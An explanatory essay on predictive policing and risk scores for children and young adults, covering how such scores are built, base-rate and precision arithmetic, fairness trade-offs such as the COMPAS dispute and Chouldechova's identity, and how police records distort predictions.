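# Predictive policing and risk scores for young people: harms, bias and fairness

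## How young people are scored and what the scores are used for

Person-based predictive policing uses data to pick out individuals who seem likely to offend. When those individuals are children (under 18) or young adults, other bodies are often involved alongside the police. Councils, schools and youth justice services (in England and Wales, the local teams that work with children in trouble with the law) hold records on absence, exclusion, family difficulties and earlier offences. Some agencies combine such records into a risk score, a number or grade meant to show how likely a person is to offend, reoffend or be exploited. They then watch the high scorers, visit them or offer them help. Supporters hope to reach children before anyone gets hurt. Critics argue that the scores carry over the bias in police records, mark children out as criminals, and bring more policing to families who are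 already heavily policed.

Crime mapping differs from scoring individuals, though people often call both "predictive policing". *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, Babuta's doctoral thesis on British forces, separates the two by what they forecast. Mapping software uses past crimes to estimate where the next ones will happen. This works partly because the risk of burglary rises for a while in homes near a recent break-in. A wrong forecast about a street wastes a patrol's time and may lead officers to stop whoever happens to be there. When the forecast is about a person, the error can stay in a file under that person's name.

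The argument for forecasting who will offend is that a small group accounts for much of the crime, so if services could find that group early, a little effort might prevent a lot of it. Prolific offenders made up 9% of offenders in England and Wales but accounted for 52% of convictions between 2001 and 2021, according to the Ministry of Justice's *A Profile of Repeat Offending by Children and Young People* (2025). But analysts identified this group afterwards, by counting convictions, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone can tell at age 11 or 14 who will belong to it.

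### Three uses

Police use target lists to pick out people for extra attention. An officer's nomination may be enough to put someone on a list, or a points system may rank the candidates. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a points system for its lists of expected offenders.

Scores built from school and social care records cover children at an earlier stage, when they may never have committed an offence. In Bristol, England, the council and police pooled family records to score children's risks. The usual justification for such scores is that flagged children will get help.

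Professionals use structured risk instruments after a young person has committed an offence. These instruments are fixed questionnaires for rating the young person's risk, and the professional who fills one in has normally met the young person. Two of the best known are SAVRY (the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth) and YLS/CMI (the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory).

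Evidence about one of these uses doesn't automatically apply to another. Even if a questionnaire sorts convicted teenagers fairly well, it doesn't follow that a database can sort a whole school year. Babuta makes a related distinction between triage and individual assessment. Triage filters a long list of cases to decide who needs a closer look, while assessment works out what is going on with one person and what might help. Many tools that their makers describe as risk assessments can only do triage, and problems arise when staff treat the output as a finding about the individual.

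### From outcome to action

Suppose a council wants to know which of its eleven-year-olds will commit serious violence before they turn 18. No database records the behaviour directly, so the council must use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for it, such as an arrest, a conviction or a caution (a formal police warning that goes on record). Somebody must also decide which offences count as serious violence. The Department for Education's *Education, children's social care and offending* (2022) used a list that broadly covered the gravest violence and robbery, along with a range of weapons-possession offences, so a boy who carried a weapon can be in the same category as one who used a weapon.

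The term "prolific" is defined even more loosely. In the Ministry of Justice's *Prolific Offenders* (2017), analysts acknowledged that there was no common definition and proposed one. They excluded everyone with fewer than four previous sanctions (convictions or cautions), calculated the average number for each age group among the rest, and used those averages to set the thresholds. To count as prolific, a child aged 10 to 17 needed at least 4 previous sanctions, a young adult aged 18 to 20 at least 8, and an older adult at least 16, with further rules about the age at which the sanctions were received. The analysts then asked readers whether they agreed with the definition. Their method was reasonable, but other reasonable methods would have classed a different set of people as prolific.

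The council next gathers records, and any information missing from them will also be missing from the score. The Ministry of Justice's *Patterns of education, social care and youth offending* (2026) links school, social care and police files on about 3.13 million pupils in England. It leaves out those who attended independent schools because the data do not record their characteristics. A score that relied on the same school records would have little information about a privately educated child. Joining files can also introduce errors. For its 2025 profile of repeat offenders, the Ministry of Justice had no common identity number, so its software matched people by probability. Typing errors, nicknames and changes of address can cause such software to treat one person as two, or two people as one. A few bad matches hardly matter in a research paper, but in a working system a single one could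 put a stranger's convictions on a child's file.

Then a person or a procedure decides how much each factor should count, and someone chooses a threshold. The threshold may simply reflect capacity, even though it often looks technical. For example, a service with fifty places will flag its fifty highest scorers, so a child it doesn't flag might be flagged in the next town.

The same flag can lead to a visit from a youth worker, a social worker or two police officers, and the score does not determine which. It may also lead to no action. In June 2026, some members of a panel that advises the British government on such tools pointed out that identifying a concern about a child does not create the capacity to act on it (Ministry of Justice, *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice*, 2026). Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) note in *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence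 and machine learning* that intensive measures can leave low-risk young people worse off by disrupting the things that protect them.

### Checklists, professional ratings and machine learning

The main technical difference between tools is how they weight factors. A points checklist has fixed weights that anyone can read. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui give the example of the Salient Factor Score, a 1970s American tool for parole decisions, which assigned points for prior convictions, age at first arrest, a history of escape and drug dependency. The total put the person in a risk category. This kind of early checklist is easy to audit, but it relies almost entirely on the past, so a person can do little to lower the score. Later tools added factors that can change, such as parental supervision, schooling and friends. YLS/CMI is one of these later tools, and staff who use it are meant to repeat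 the assessment as the case goes on.

Structured professional ratings such as SAVRY give the assessor a set list of factors to consider but no formula for combining them. The assessor weighs the factors and judges whether the risk is low, moderate or high. This flexibility lets an assessor decide that one fact about a boy outweighs everything else, but it also means that two assessors may rate the same boy differently.

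Developers train a machine-learning model on thousands or millions of past cases with known outcomes, and the software adjusts the weights itself to bring its predictions closer to those outcomes. It can pick up combinations that a simple sum misses. For instance, absence from school might matter a great deal after an exclusion and hardly at all otherwise. People still choose the outcome to predict, the records to use and the threshold. The patterns the software finds may be hard to explain to the families they concern, which is why the British panel suggested starting with simple methods.

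Structured methods of some kind are clearly more accurate than unaided opinion. Babuta cites a review of 136 studies, across many fields, in which statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgement and less accurate in only eight. In a small experiment from 1979, teachers and psychiatrists who saw an offender's whole case file were more inclined to call him a risk than those who saw part of it. The researchers concluded that the raters looked for signs of danger and found more of them the more they read. This is good evidence against relying on hunches, though little of it concerns children, and it doesn't settle whether a formula is better than a structured rating. Babuta also cites research in which violence assessments that left some room for professional judgement did better than purely statistical ones. Moving from checklists to machine learning seems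 to add much less. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui found only five studies that combined machine learning with structured instruments for young offenders, and the improvements were generally marginal.

### What a flag is worth

A yes/no prediction has four possible outcomes. The tool can flag a child who goes on to offend (a true positive), flag one who does not (a false positive), fail to flag one who offends (a false negative), or correctly leave unflagged one who does not (a true negative). The usual measures of accuracy are ratios calculated from the number of children in each group.

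Suppose 200 of 10,000 children will offend seriously. The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 2%. A tool that correctly flags 70% of the 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800 would flag 1,120 children, of whom 140 will offend seriously and 980 will not. It would miss 60 future offenders.

- The false positive rate is 980 out of 9,800, or 10%: among those who do not go on to offend, the share wrongly flagged.
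- The false negative rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%: among those who do go on to offend, the share missed.
- Precision is 140 out of 1,120, or 12.5%: among those flagged, the share who do go on to offend.

So seven in every eight flags are wrong, even though the tool's error rates sound respectable. There are 49 times as many non-offenders as offenders, so wrongly flagging a small share of non-offenders produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of offenders.

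The tool has some predictive value. A flagged child is over six times as likely to offend as the average child, and the flagged ninth of the population contains 70% of the future offenders. A service might accept those odds if the flag leads to an offer of free tutoring. The errors are more harmful if it leads to police visits, because 980 children would be visited on the basis of a wrong forecast. Overall accuracy doesn't help in deciding whether to use the tool, since it is correct for 89.6% of the children and a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for about 98%.

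Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If a stricter threshold flagged only 40% of the offenders and 2% of everyone else, precision would rise to 29% (80 of the 276 people flagged), but 120 offenders would be missed instead of 60.

Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), a single figure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-offender, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The yes/no tool in the example has an AUC of 0.80, counting ties as half. The AUC doesn't take the base rate into account, so the same tool can have a good AUC and a precision of 12.5%. None of these figures compares groups of children, which requires separate standards such as calibration (the same score means the same rate of offending in every group) and error-rate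 balance (equal false positive and false negative rates across groups).

The 2% in the example is invented, but it is roughly the right size. The Department for Education found that, among 1.63 million English pupils, about 5% had a caution or sentence for any offence between the ages of 10 and 17, 1.1% had one for serious violence, and 0.8% met the definition of a prolific offender. The Ministry of Justice's 2026 data, which run to age 21, include only about 2,400 young people with a knife offence, fewer than one in a thousand. The table applies the same imaginary tool to each of these outcomes.

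| Outcome | Number per 10,000 | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any caution or sentence | 500 | 1,300 | 350 | 27% |
| Illustration above | 200 | 1,120 | 140 | 12.5% |
| Serious violence | 110 | 1,066 | 77 | 7% |
| Prolific offending | 80 | 1,048 | 56 | 5% |
| Knife offence | 8 | 1,005 | 6 | 0.6% |

A real tool's error rates would vary from row to row, but the more serious and rarer the offence, the larger the share of flags that is likely to be false. Predictions are easier to get right for young people who have already offended, because reoffending is far more common than offending. If 40% of a group would reoffend, about 82% of the same tool's flags would be correct.

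### The 80% statistic

The British government, which is exploring machine learning for early intervention, often argues for acting early by citing the figure that 80% of prolific adult offenders got their first caution or conviction as children. The Ministry of Justice opened its account of the advisory panel's first meeting with this figure. It comes from the ministry's *Prolific Offenders* (2019), which gives it as 79%, and it covers adults who met the strict definition above, with 16 or more previous sanctions.

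Later documents word this differently. The Ministry of Justice's *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026), a policy paper that cites the 2019 statistics, says the same people "began offending as children", and its press release *Youth Justice overhaul to keep streets safer* (2026) says they "committed their first crime as a child". The data record when the authorities first dealt with someone, which is not necessarily when that person first offended. A more serious mistake would be to treat the share of this group who had contact with the authorities as children as the chance that a child with such contact will end up in the group.

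In the terms of the worked example, 79% is the catch rate of a very crude tool that flags every child with a caution or conviction. Its false negative rate is 21%. Its precision, the share of those children who become prolific adult offenders, cannot be calculated from the 79% alone. For example, if 800 of 1,000 prolific adult offenders had a childhood record, the catch rate is 80%. The precision would be 20% if 4,000 children of their generation had records, but 2% if 40,000 did.

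Multiplying the share of offenders who had a warning sign by the base rate of offending, then dividing by the share of everyone who had the sign, gives the share of people with the sign who offended. In the Ministry of Justice's 2026 data, 74% of young people with a caution or sentence had been persistently absent from school, meaning that they had missed at least a tenth of their sessions in a year. But 45% of all pupils had been persistently absent, and only 5% had a caution or sentence. The share of persistently absent pupils with a caution or sentence was therefore 0.74 × 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 8%, which matches the ministry's direct count. The Department for Education has also warned about the difference between the two shares, pointing out that 76% of children with a serious violence offence had at some time been eligible for free school meals, while only 2% of children eligible for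 free meals had such an offence.

The nearest available figure in the reverse direction, from childhood convictions to later ones, comes from the Ministry of Justice's 2025 profile. It followed 1,266 people who had at least three convictions for offences committed before 18 and another for an offence at 18, a group much more entrenched in offending than children with a single caution. Between the ages of 18 and 22, 9% were convicted of eight or more offences. The share rose with the number of youth convictions, from 6% of those with three to 16% of those with ten or more. These figures probably understate lifetime reoffending somewhat, because the follow-up ends at 22 and some recent court cases are missing. However, eight convictions is a lower threshold than the sixteen previous sanctions used for the 80% figure.

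The same profile also gives some support to the case for early help. About 82% of the group had more than one conviction for offences at ages 18 to 22, so a long childhood record does predict further convictions. It is a poor predictor of the extreme outcome that the 80% statistic describes.

Permanent exclusion from school looks like a stronger warning sign than a caution or poor attendance, but its timing weakens it as a predictor. In the Ministry of Justice's 2026 data, 53% of permanently excluded pupils had a caution or sentence by age 21. However, the Ministry's summary of the same research shows that only 59% of the permanent exclusions among young offenders came before the first offence. Persistent absence came before the first offence in 97% of cases, but nearly half of all pupils have been persistently absent.

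### Age

Criminologists describe an age-crime curve in which offending climbs through the early teens, peaks in late adolescence and falls through the twenties. Most young people who offend stop without becoming adult criminals. The Ministry of Justice's 2026 data show the rise. Of the young people with a caution or sentence by 21, 61% committed their first recorded offence between 15 and 19, and only 12% of first knife offences came before 15. A score calculated at 11 therefore predicts events that are mostly four or more years away, after puberty and a change of school. One member of the British panel similarly warned that children change quickly between 11 and 15 and that early trends may not continue.

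Young people tend to offend less as they get older, so their existing scores can become outdated. In the Ministry of Justice's summary, 47% of those whose first offence was antisocial or acquisitive (such as vandalism, drug possession or theft) had committed another offence of any kind by 21, compared with 60% of those whose first offence involved a knife. Only 5% of the knife group went on to another knife offence. A boy listed at 16 as a likely knife offender may no longer fit that description by 19, but a checklist that counts past convictions will still count the one that put him on the list. Unless someone reassesses him or the tool gives old events less weight, his score will stay the same while his risk falls. This decline is an average, and it is slower for young people with the longest records.

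The meaning of a criminal record also changes over time. Courts and police sentenced or cautioned almost 107,000 children in 2009/10 and about 13,000 in 2024/25. The Ministry of Justice credits this fall of about 88% to early intervention, diversion (dealing with an offence outside formal prosecution) and fewer unnecessary prosecutions. According to *New youth justice diversion statistics for 2025*, nearly half of youth justice outcomes now involve neither a caution nor a court. The adults behind the 80% figure had their last recorded sanction between 2000 and 2016, so most of them grew up when police gave cautions far more freely. Children cautioned in 2026 are a smaller and more troubled group, and a model trained on the older cases would give their cautions the wrong weight.

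## Why a risk score cannot meet every standard of fairness

The accuracy measures described so far treat everyone a tool scores as one population. Each can also be calculated separately for two groups within that population, such as Black and white children or boys and girls. A fairness standard requires certain measures to be equal for both groups. Researchers have proposed many such standards, but most of the argument over risk scores is about three of them. In the formulas, P(flag | A) means the share of group A that the tool flags, and any further condition after the bar narrows the group.

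- Demographic parity: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B). The tool flags the same share of each group. This answers the complaint that one community gets more of the attention, whatever the reason.
- Calibration: P(reoffends | score s, A) = P(reoffends | score s, B), for every score s. This answers the complaint that a 7 on one child's file stands for a different risk from a 7 on another's.
- Error-rate balance: P(flag | does not reoffend, A) = P(flag | does not reoffend, B), and P(no flag | reoffends, A) = P(no flag | reoffends, B). This answers the complaint of a young person who stayed out of trouble, got flagged anyway, and would have run a smaller risk of it in another group.

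Calibration applies to a graded score. Its nearest equivalent for a yes/no flag is equal precision, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls predictive parity.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these standards drew public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores adult defendants in American courts from 1 to 10. It relies on a questionnaire and does not use race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had not flagged 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. The journalists concluded that the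 tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the developer, replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again, and ProPublica's own counts support this: 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and said it had failed to show racial bias. But the dispute was mostly about which measure should be equal across the two groups. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, while Northpointe wanted equal precision, meaning the share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest. No imperfect tool could have achieved both in this population.

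### Chouldechova's identity

The reason is an arithmetic relationship that Chouldechova derived from the four possible outcomes of a yes/no prediction. In a group of N people where a share p reoffends (the base rate), there are pN reoffenders and (1 − p)N others. PPV is precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

The tool catches every reoffender it doesn't miss:

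true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one. At 60% precision, for instance, every 60 correct flags bring 40 wrong ones:

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of reoffending in the group, or the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender. The term (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each correct flag, and 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the last two terms are identical, so any difference in base rates produces a difference in false positive rates. The only exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and one that flags no reoffenders.

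ProPublica's counts necessarily fit the formula. The base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Multiplying the three terms gives a false positive rate of 0.45 for Black defendants (1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72) and 0.23 for white defendants (0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52).

### Two groups of young people

A study of young offenders in Catalonia recorded reoffending rates of 46% in one group (A) and 32% in another (B). Suppose a tool scores 1,000 young people from each group, with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both. In group A, 460 reoffend and the tool flags 276 of them. At 60% precision, it must also flag 184 of the 540 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 34%. In group B, it flags 192 of the 320 who reoffend and 128 of the 680 who do not, a false positive rate of 19%. Among young people who do not reoffend, those in group A are therefore nearly twice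 as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The agency can equalise a different measure instead. The table lists mathematically possible combinations, though a real tool might lack the information to achieve them.

| Held equal | Group | Flagged per 1,000 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | A | 460 | 34% | 40% | 60% |
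| | B | 320 | 19% | 40% | 60% |
| Precision and false positive rate | A | 254 | 19% | 67% | 60% |
| | B | 320 | 19% | 40% | 60% |
| Both error rates | A | 411 | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| | B | 362 | 25% | 40% | 53% |

Matching the false positive rates at 60% precision means missing about 308 of group A's 460 reoffenders instead of 184. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off for COMPAS, which would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thought it might be better in some cases to let precision differ. A flag on someone in group B would then be weaker evidence than a flag on someone in group A, and staff would have good reason to interpret the two differently.

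Demographic parity also conflicts with other standards of fairness. If the tool flagged 390 people in each group at 60% precision, it would catch 234 reoffenders in each. But among those it didn't flag, 37% of group A and 14% of group B would go on to reoffend, so being unflagged would indicate a much higher risk in group A than in group B.

When a score covers a whole school population and the outcome is rare, the odds p/(1 − p) are almost equal to the base rate p, so a group with twice the recorded rate gets about twice the false positive rate. If the base rates are 2% and 1%, and both groups have a precision of 12.5% and a false negative rate of 30%, the false positive rates are about 10% and 5%. This five-point difference is smaller than the fifteen-point difference in the Catalan example, but the ratio between the groups is slightly larger. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for comparing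 ratios because absolute differences can hide disproportionate harm when the rates are low.

### The theorem for graded scores

Most tools give a score before anyone chooses a threshold for a yes-or-no decision, and the conflict between fairness standards can arise even at that stage. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that a score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

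If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number who reoffend. For example, ten people at 0.3 contribute 3 to the total, and three of them reoffend. Let p be the share of the group that reoffends, y the average score of reoffenders, and x the average score of everyone else. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This is closely related to Chouldechova's identity. If reoffenders average 0.55 in both groups of the example, non-reoffenders must average 0.38 in group A and 0.21 in group B. With unequal base rates, both groups can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

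Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in a situation close to one of the two exceptions. This result holds however the score is produced, so it would also apply to a panel of experienced social workers who rated risk numerically.

A calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. The theorem applies to the score, but error rates depend on how an agency uses it, and the agency can set a different threshold for each group. The decisions will then have unequal precision, which follows from Chouldechova's identity.

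Recent theory has mostly extended this result. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, showed that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three standards that closely match those above. They also proved that passing a finite checklist of fairness tests never certifies a tool as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further test will find a difference. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness but a weaker reason to distrust a particular tool, since any difference between the groups counts in the proof as a possible violation, including differences nobody would object to.

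### Dropping protected traits

Keeping race and sex out of a score means that no child can get a higher score simply for being Black, and anyone can check the list of inputs, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. COMPAS left out race and still had unequal error rates. Almost every useful predictor, including neighbourhood, exclusion and earlier police contact, is linked to race to some degree.

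Leaving out a trait such as sex can also make a score less fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that read the scores the same way for both sexes would have treated women too harshly, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this. A score for teenagers that ignored sex would probably overstate girls' risk in the same way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, found that American rules contradict each other on whether a tool may use certain demographic features.

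A more ambitious version removes every trace of group membership, including traces in other variables. Smola and Smola proved that this fails completely when base rates differ. If the remaining data are unrelated to group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, they are also unrelated to reoffending. Removing only some of the traces is possible, but it reduces predictive power more when the gap in base rates is larger.

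### Separate thresholds

An agency can leave the scores unchanged and set a higher threshold for flagging people in one group than in the other. This is the most direct way to balance error rates, and everyone can see what the agency is doing. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated such thresholds for violent reoffending in Broward County. They assumed that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which puts the best single threshold at a 25% risk. Under the same assumption, the best thresholds that equalised false positive rates were 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

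Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that using separate risk thresholds for Black and white defendants can hurt both groups. Some white defendants are detained at a level of risk that society had decided to tolerate. If most victims of violence live in the same community as the offender, the more lenient threshold for Black defendants leaves Black neighbourhoods less protected. This argument assumes that the costs are the same for everyone, though, and they acknowledge that detention may do more social damage in Black communities. If it does, weighing costs and benefits justifies a separate threshold without a rule about error rates.

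Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision, which requires flags to be right equally often in each group. Suppose a tool flags everyone with a score of 60% or more. If most flagged people in group A score near 90% and most in group B score near 60%, flags will be right more often in group A, even though every score is correct. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives the most accurate way to equalise precision. The method gives each group its own rule and may decide some cases at random, so two children in the same group with the same score could get different decisions, which a youth justice worker would struggle to explain to a parent.

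### Penalties during training

Developers can also build fairness into the training of a machine-learning model. They add a penalty for, say, scoring non-reoffenders in one group higher than those in the other, which reduces the gap but loses some accuracy. This method handles many variables at once and doesn't require visibly different thresholds for each group.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out where the unfairness goes. For a yes/no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall, they add up the miscalibration within groups and the gaps in average score between people with the same outcome, weighting each part by how many people it affects and how mixed the groups are. The total always equals

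mean squared error × (group A's share of reoffenders − group A's share of non-reoffenders)

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if they did not. In the Catalan example, group A makes up 59% of reoffenders and 44% of non-reoffenders, and no training method can change those shares. A penalty that does not change accuracy therefore only shifts unfairness from one form to another, and a penalty that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total usually grew.

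The total is a net figure, so a bias against a group in one place can cancel a bias in its favour elsewhere, and a low total doesn't guarantee that either group will be satisfied. Someone who cares far more about false accusations than about calibration may still find a penalty worthwhile. Halving the mean squared error halves the total, which is a reason to try better information first, although the scope for this is limited when scores are calculated years before the event.

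### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that unequal error rates are not evidence of a biased tool. For example, suppose every young person has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, a score correctly identifies each person's risk, and the agency flags everyone at 60%. To produce the Catalan base rates, 650 of every 1,000 people in group A must be at the higher risk, and 300 of every 1,000 in group B.

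In group A, 260 of the flagged people do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 48%. In group B, 120 do not, a rate of 18%. The false negative rates are 15% in group A and 44% in group B. Yet the agency applies the same rule to everyone, and any two people with the same risk get the same treatment. The error rates differ only because more of group A is above the cutoff.

A group's false positive rate can also fall while the group becomes worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine police starting to arrest many Black people for minor drug offences, with courts releasing them as low risks. The number of Black people wrongly detained stays the same while the number of non-reoffenders grows, so the false positive rate falls. They also showed that the Broward rates could be equalised by making the scores of Black defendants less accurate, until they were barely better than guesses (an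 AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.76). And a demand for equal rates is hard to confine to race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups, so the same demand would require much larger adjustments between the sexes.

The usual reply is that base rates should not be taken as given. This can mean that the records are wrong. Chouldechova warns that they show who was caught, and American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If both Catalan groups really reoffended at 46% and police missed more of the reoffending in group B, a score calibrated to the records would understate group B's risk and only appear fair. The formulas cannot show how far arrests distort predictions, so that has to be judged from evidence.

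The other claim is that the difference is real but unjust, because poverty, exclusion and earlier discrimination produced it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination lies behind differences in reoffending, but say it is misleading to call a tool unfair for measuring them accurately. Some philosophers think the tool's users still bear some responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone object to using a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group when its users could reasonably improve it, especially if earlier injustice caused the lower accuracy.

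Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that a gap in error rates does not show that a tool is biased, but people in the higher-rate group can still have a complaint. In the example with perfect scores, the tool flags 260 young people in group A for something they will not do, and the score's accuracy on average does not help them. Calibration does not rule out discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores income and credit history and scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. A youth score built mainly on neighbourhood could similarly rate every low-risk child on a troubled estate as high risk.

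### When the flag brings help and when it brings surveillance

Which error matters most depends on what happens to a young person after the flag. Chouldechova considered the case where each flag brings a fixed penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then that penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. Suppose each flag leads to ten police visits. In the Catalan example, young people who do not reoffend would get an average of 3.4 visits in group A and 1.9 in group B. Those in group A have done nothing to earn the extra visits, so when a flag leads to surveillance, the false positive rate deserves the most attention.

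When a flag leads to an offer of tutoring or a youth club place, a child who needed that help but was never offered it has reason to complain. This makes the false negative rate more important and equal precision less so.

When a service has limited places, a standard similar to demographic parity becomes relevant again. Petersen and colleagues considered a service that fills its places from the highest score down, and suggested that each group's share of the places might match its share of the people who will have the outcome. Even an accurate score can fail this test. In the example with two levels of risk, group A would get 68% of the places although it has 59% of the reoffenders. Groups whose behaviour is hard to predict also tend to get less than their share of places, because their scores cluster in the middle and few of their members rank near the top.

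The threshold should change with the action too. In the framework that Corbett-Davies and Goel use, acting is worthwhile when the risk exceeds the harm and expense of acting divided by the benefit of preventing an offence. A police visit therefore needs a higher threshold than an offer of tutoring. But they apply the formula to detention, which they assume does prevent the offence. If a visit prevents only one in ten of the offences that would otherwise happen, the threshold should be ten times as high. For many outcomes, that would put the threshold above 100%, so no score could justify the visit.

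Which standard applies depends on how a scheme affects children, not on how the agency describes it. If a flag for "support" also appears on a police system and leads officers to stop the child more often, the false positive rate matters as much as it would for a list openly used to target children. Staff in either kind of scheme also need calibrated scores, since they can't weigh a score if it indicates different levels of risk for different children.

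An agency that has chosen a fairness standard still has to test whether its tool meets that standard, and few youth services have enough cases to do so. Petersen and colleagues trained a model on the records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia and tested it on a fifth of them, grouped by sex, age, origin and province. Even after they left out every group with fewer than 100 test cases, the margins of error were so wide that they found it almost impossible to tell whether the model was fair.

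## How police records distort predictions

Even a service with thousands of cases would have to test its tool against police records, which contain only the offences that came to official attention. A model trained on these records predicts recorded events, which depend on both what young people do and who was watching them. If police miss more offences in one group than in another, the error enters both the training data and the test data, so testing may not reveal it.

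### From an act to a record

Suppose two fifteen-year-old boys fight in a park. The fight enters a police database only if someone reports it or an officer sees it, an officer decides to deal with one of the boys, and someone records it as a crime.

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and officers on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Police reject some reports. The same paper gives the example of Kensington, where they tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

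Some crimes are much more likely than others to be missing from police records. American victims told the police about 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults, according to survey figures in Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Victims report more often if they are older, were injured or faced a weapon, so the police probably never hear about many fights between teenagers.

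When someone carries a knife or cannabis, there is usually no victim to report it. Police find out by patrolling and searching people, so possession records closely reflect where officers patrol and whom they search. The officer can then arrest the young person, issue a fine or give an informal warning, which normally isn't recorded as a crime.

Small differences at each step multiply. If boys from one group are 20% more likely than other boys to get caught at each of four steps, they are about twice as likely to end up with a record for the same act. But the differences don't all go in the same direction. Akpinar and her co-authors cite research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings.

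### Matching people on arrests or on offences

The most direct check would be to ask young people what they have done and compare their answers with their arrests, group by group. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this kind for American adults in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They calculated scores on four risk measures for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. One of the measures was a version of OGRS, which is used to predict reconviction in England and Wales.

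The researchers first matched Black and white people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest histories. The Black people's scores were higher by only 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range, which looks reassuring. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that people often defend British tools in a similar way, calling them objective because two people with the same age, gender and arrest record get the same prediction.

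But equal arrests need not mean equal offending. Zilka and her co-authors estimated total offences with a simple formula:

offences = arrests ÷ share of offences that lead to arrest

If police arrest one man for 10% of his drug offences and another for 5%, and both have two arrests, those arrests imply 20 offences by the first man and 40 by the second. The researchers estimated arrest rates from national surveys, using people's own accounts of drug offences and drink-driving, and victims' accounts of assault, robbery, theft and sex offences. They added the estimated missing offences to people's records and matched again. The gap between Black and white people's scores rose to between 4.5 and 11 points.

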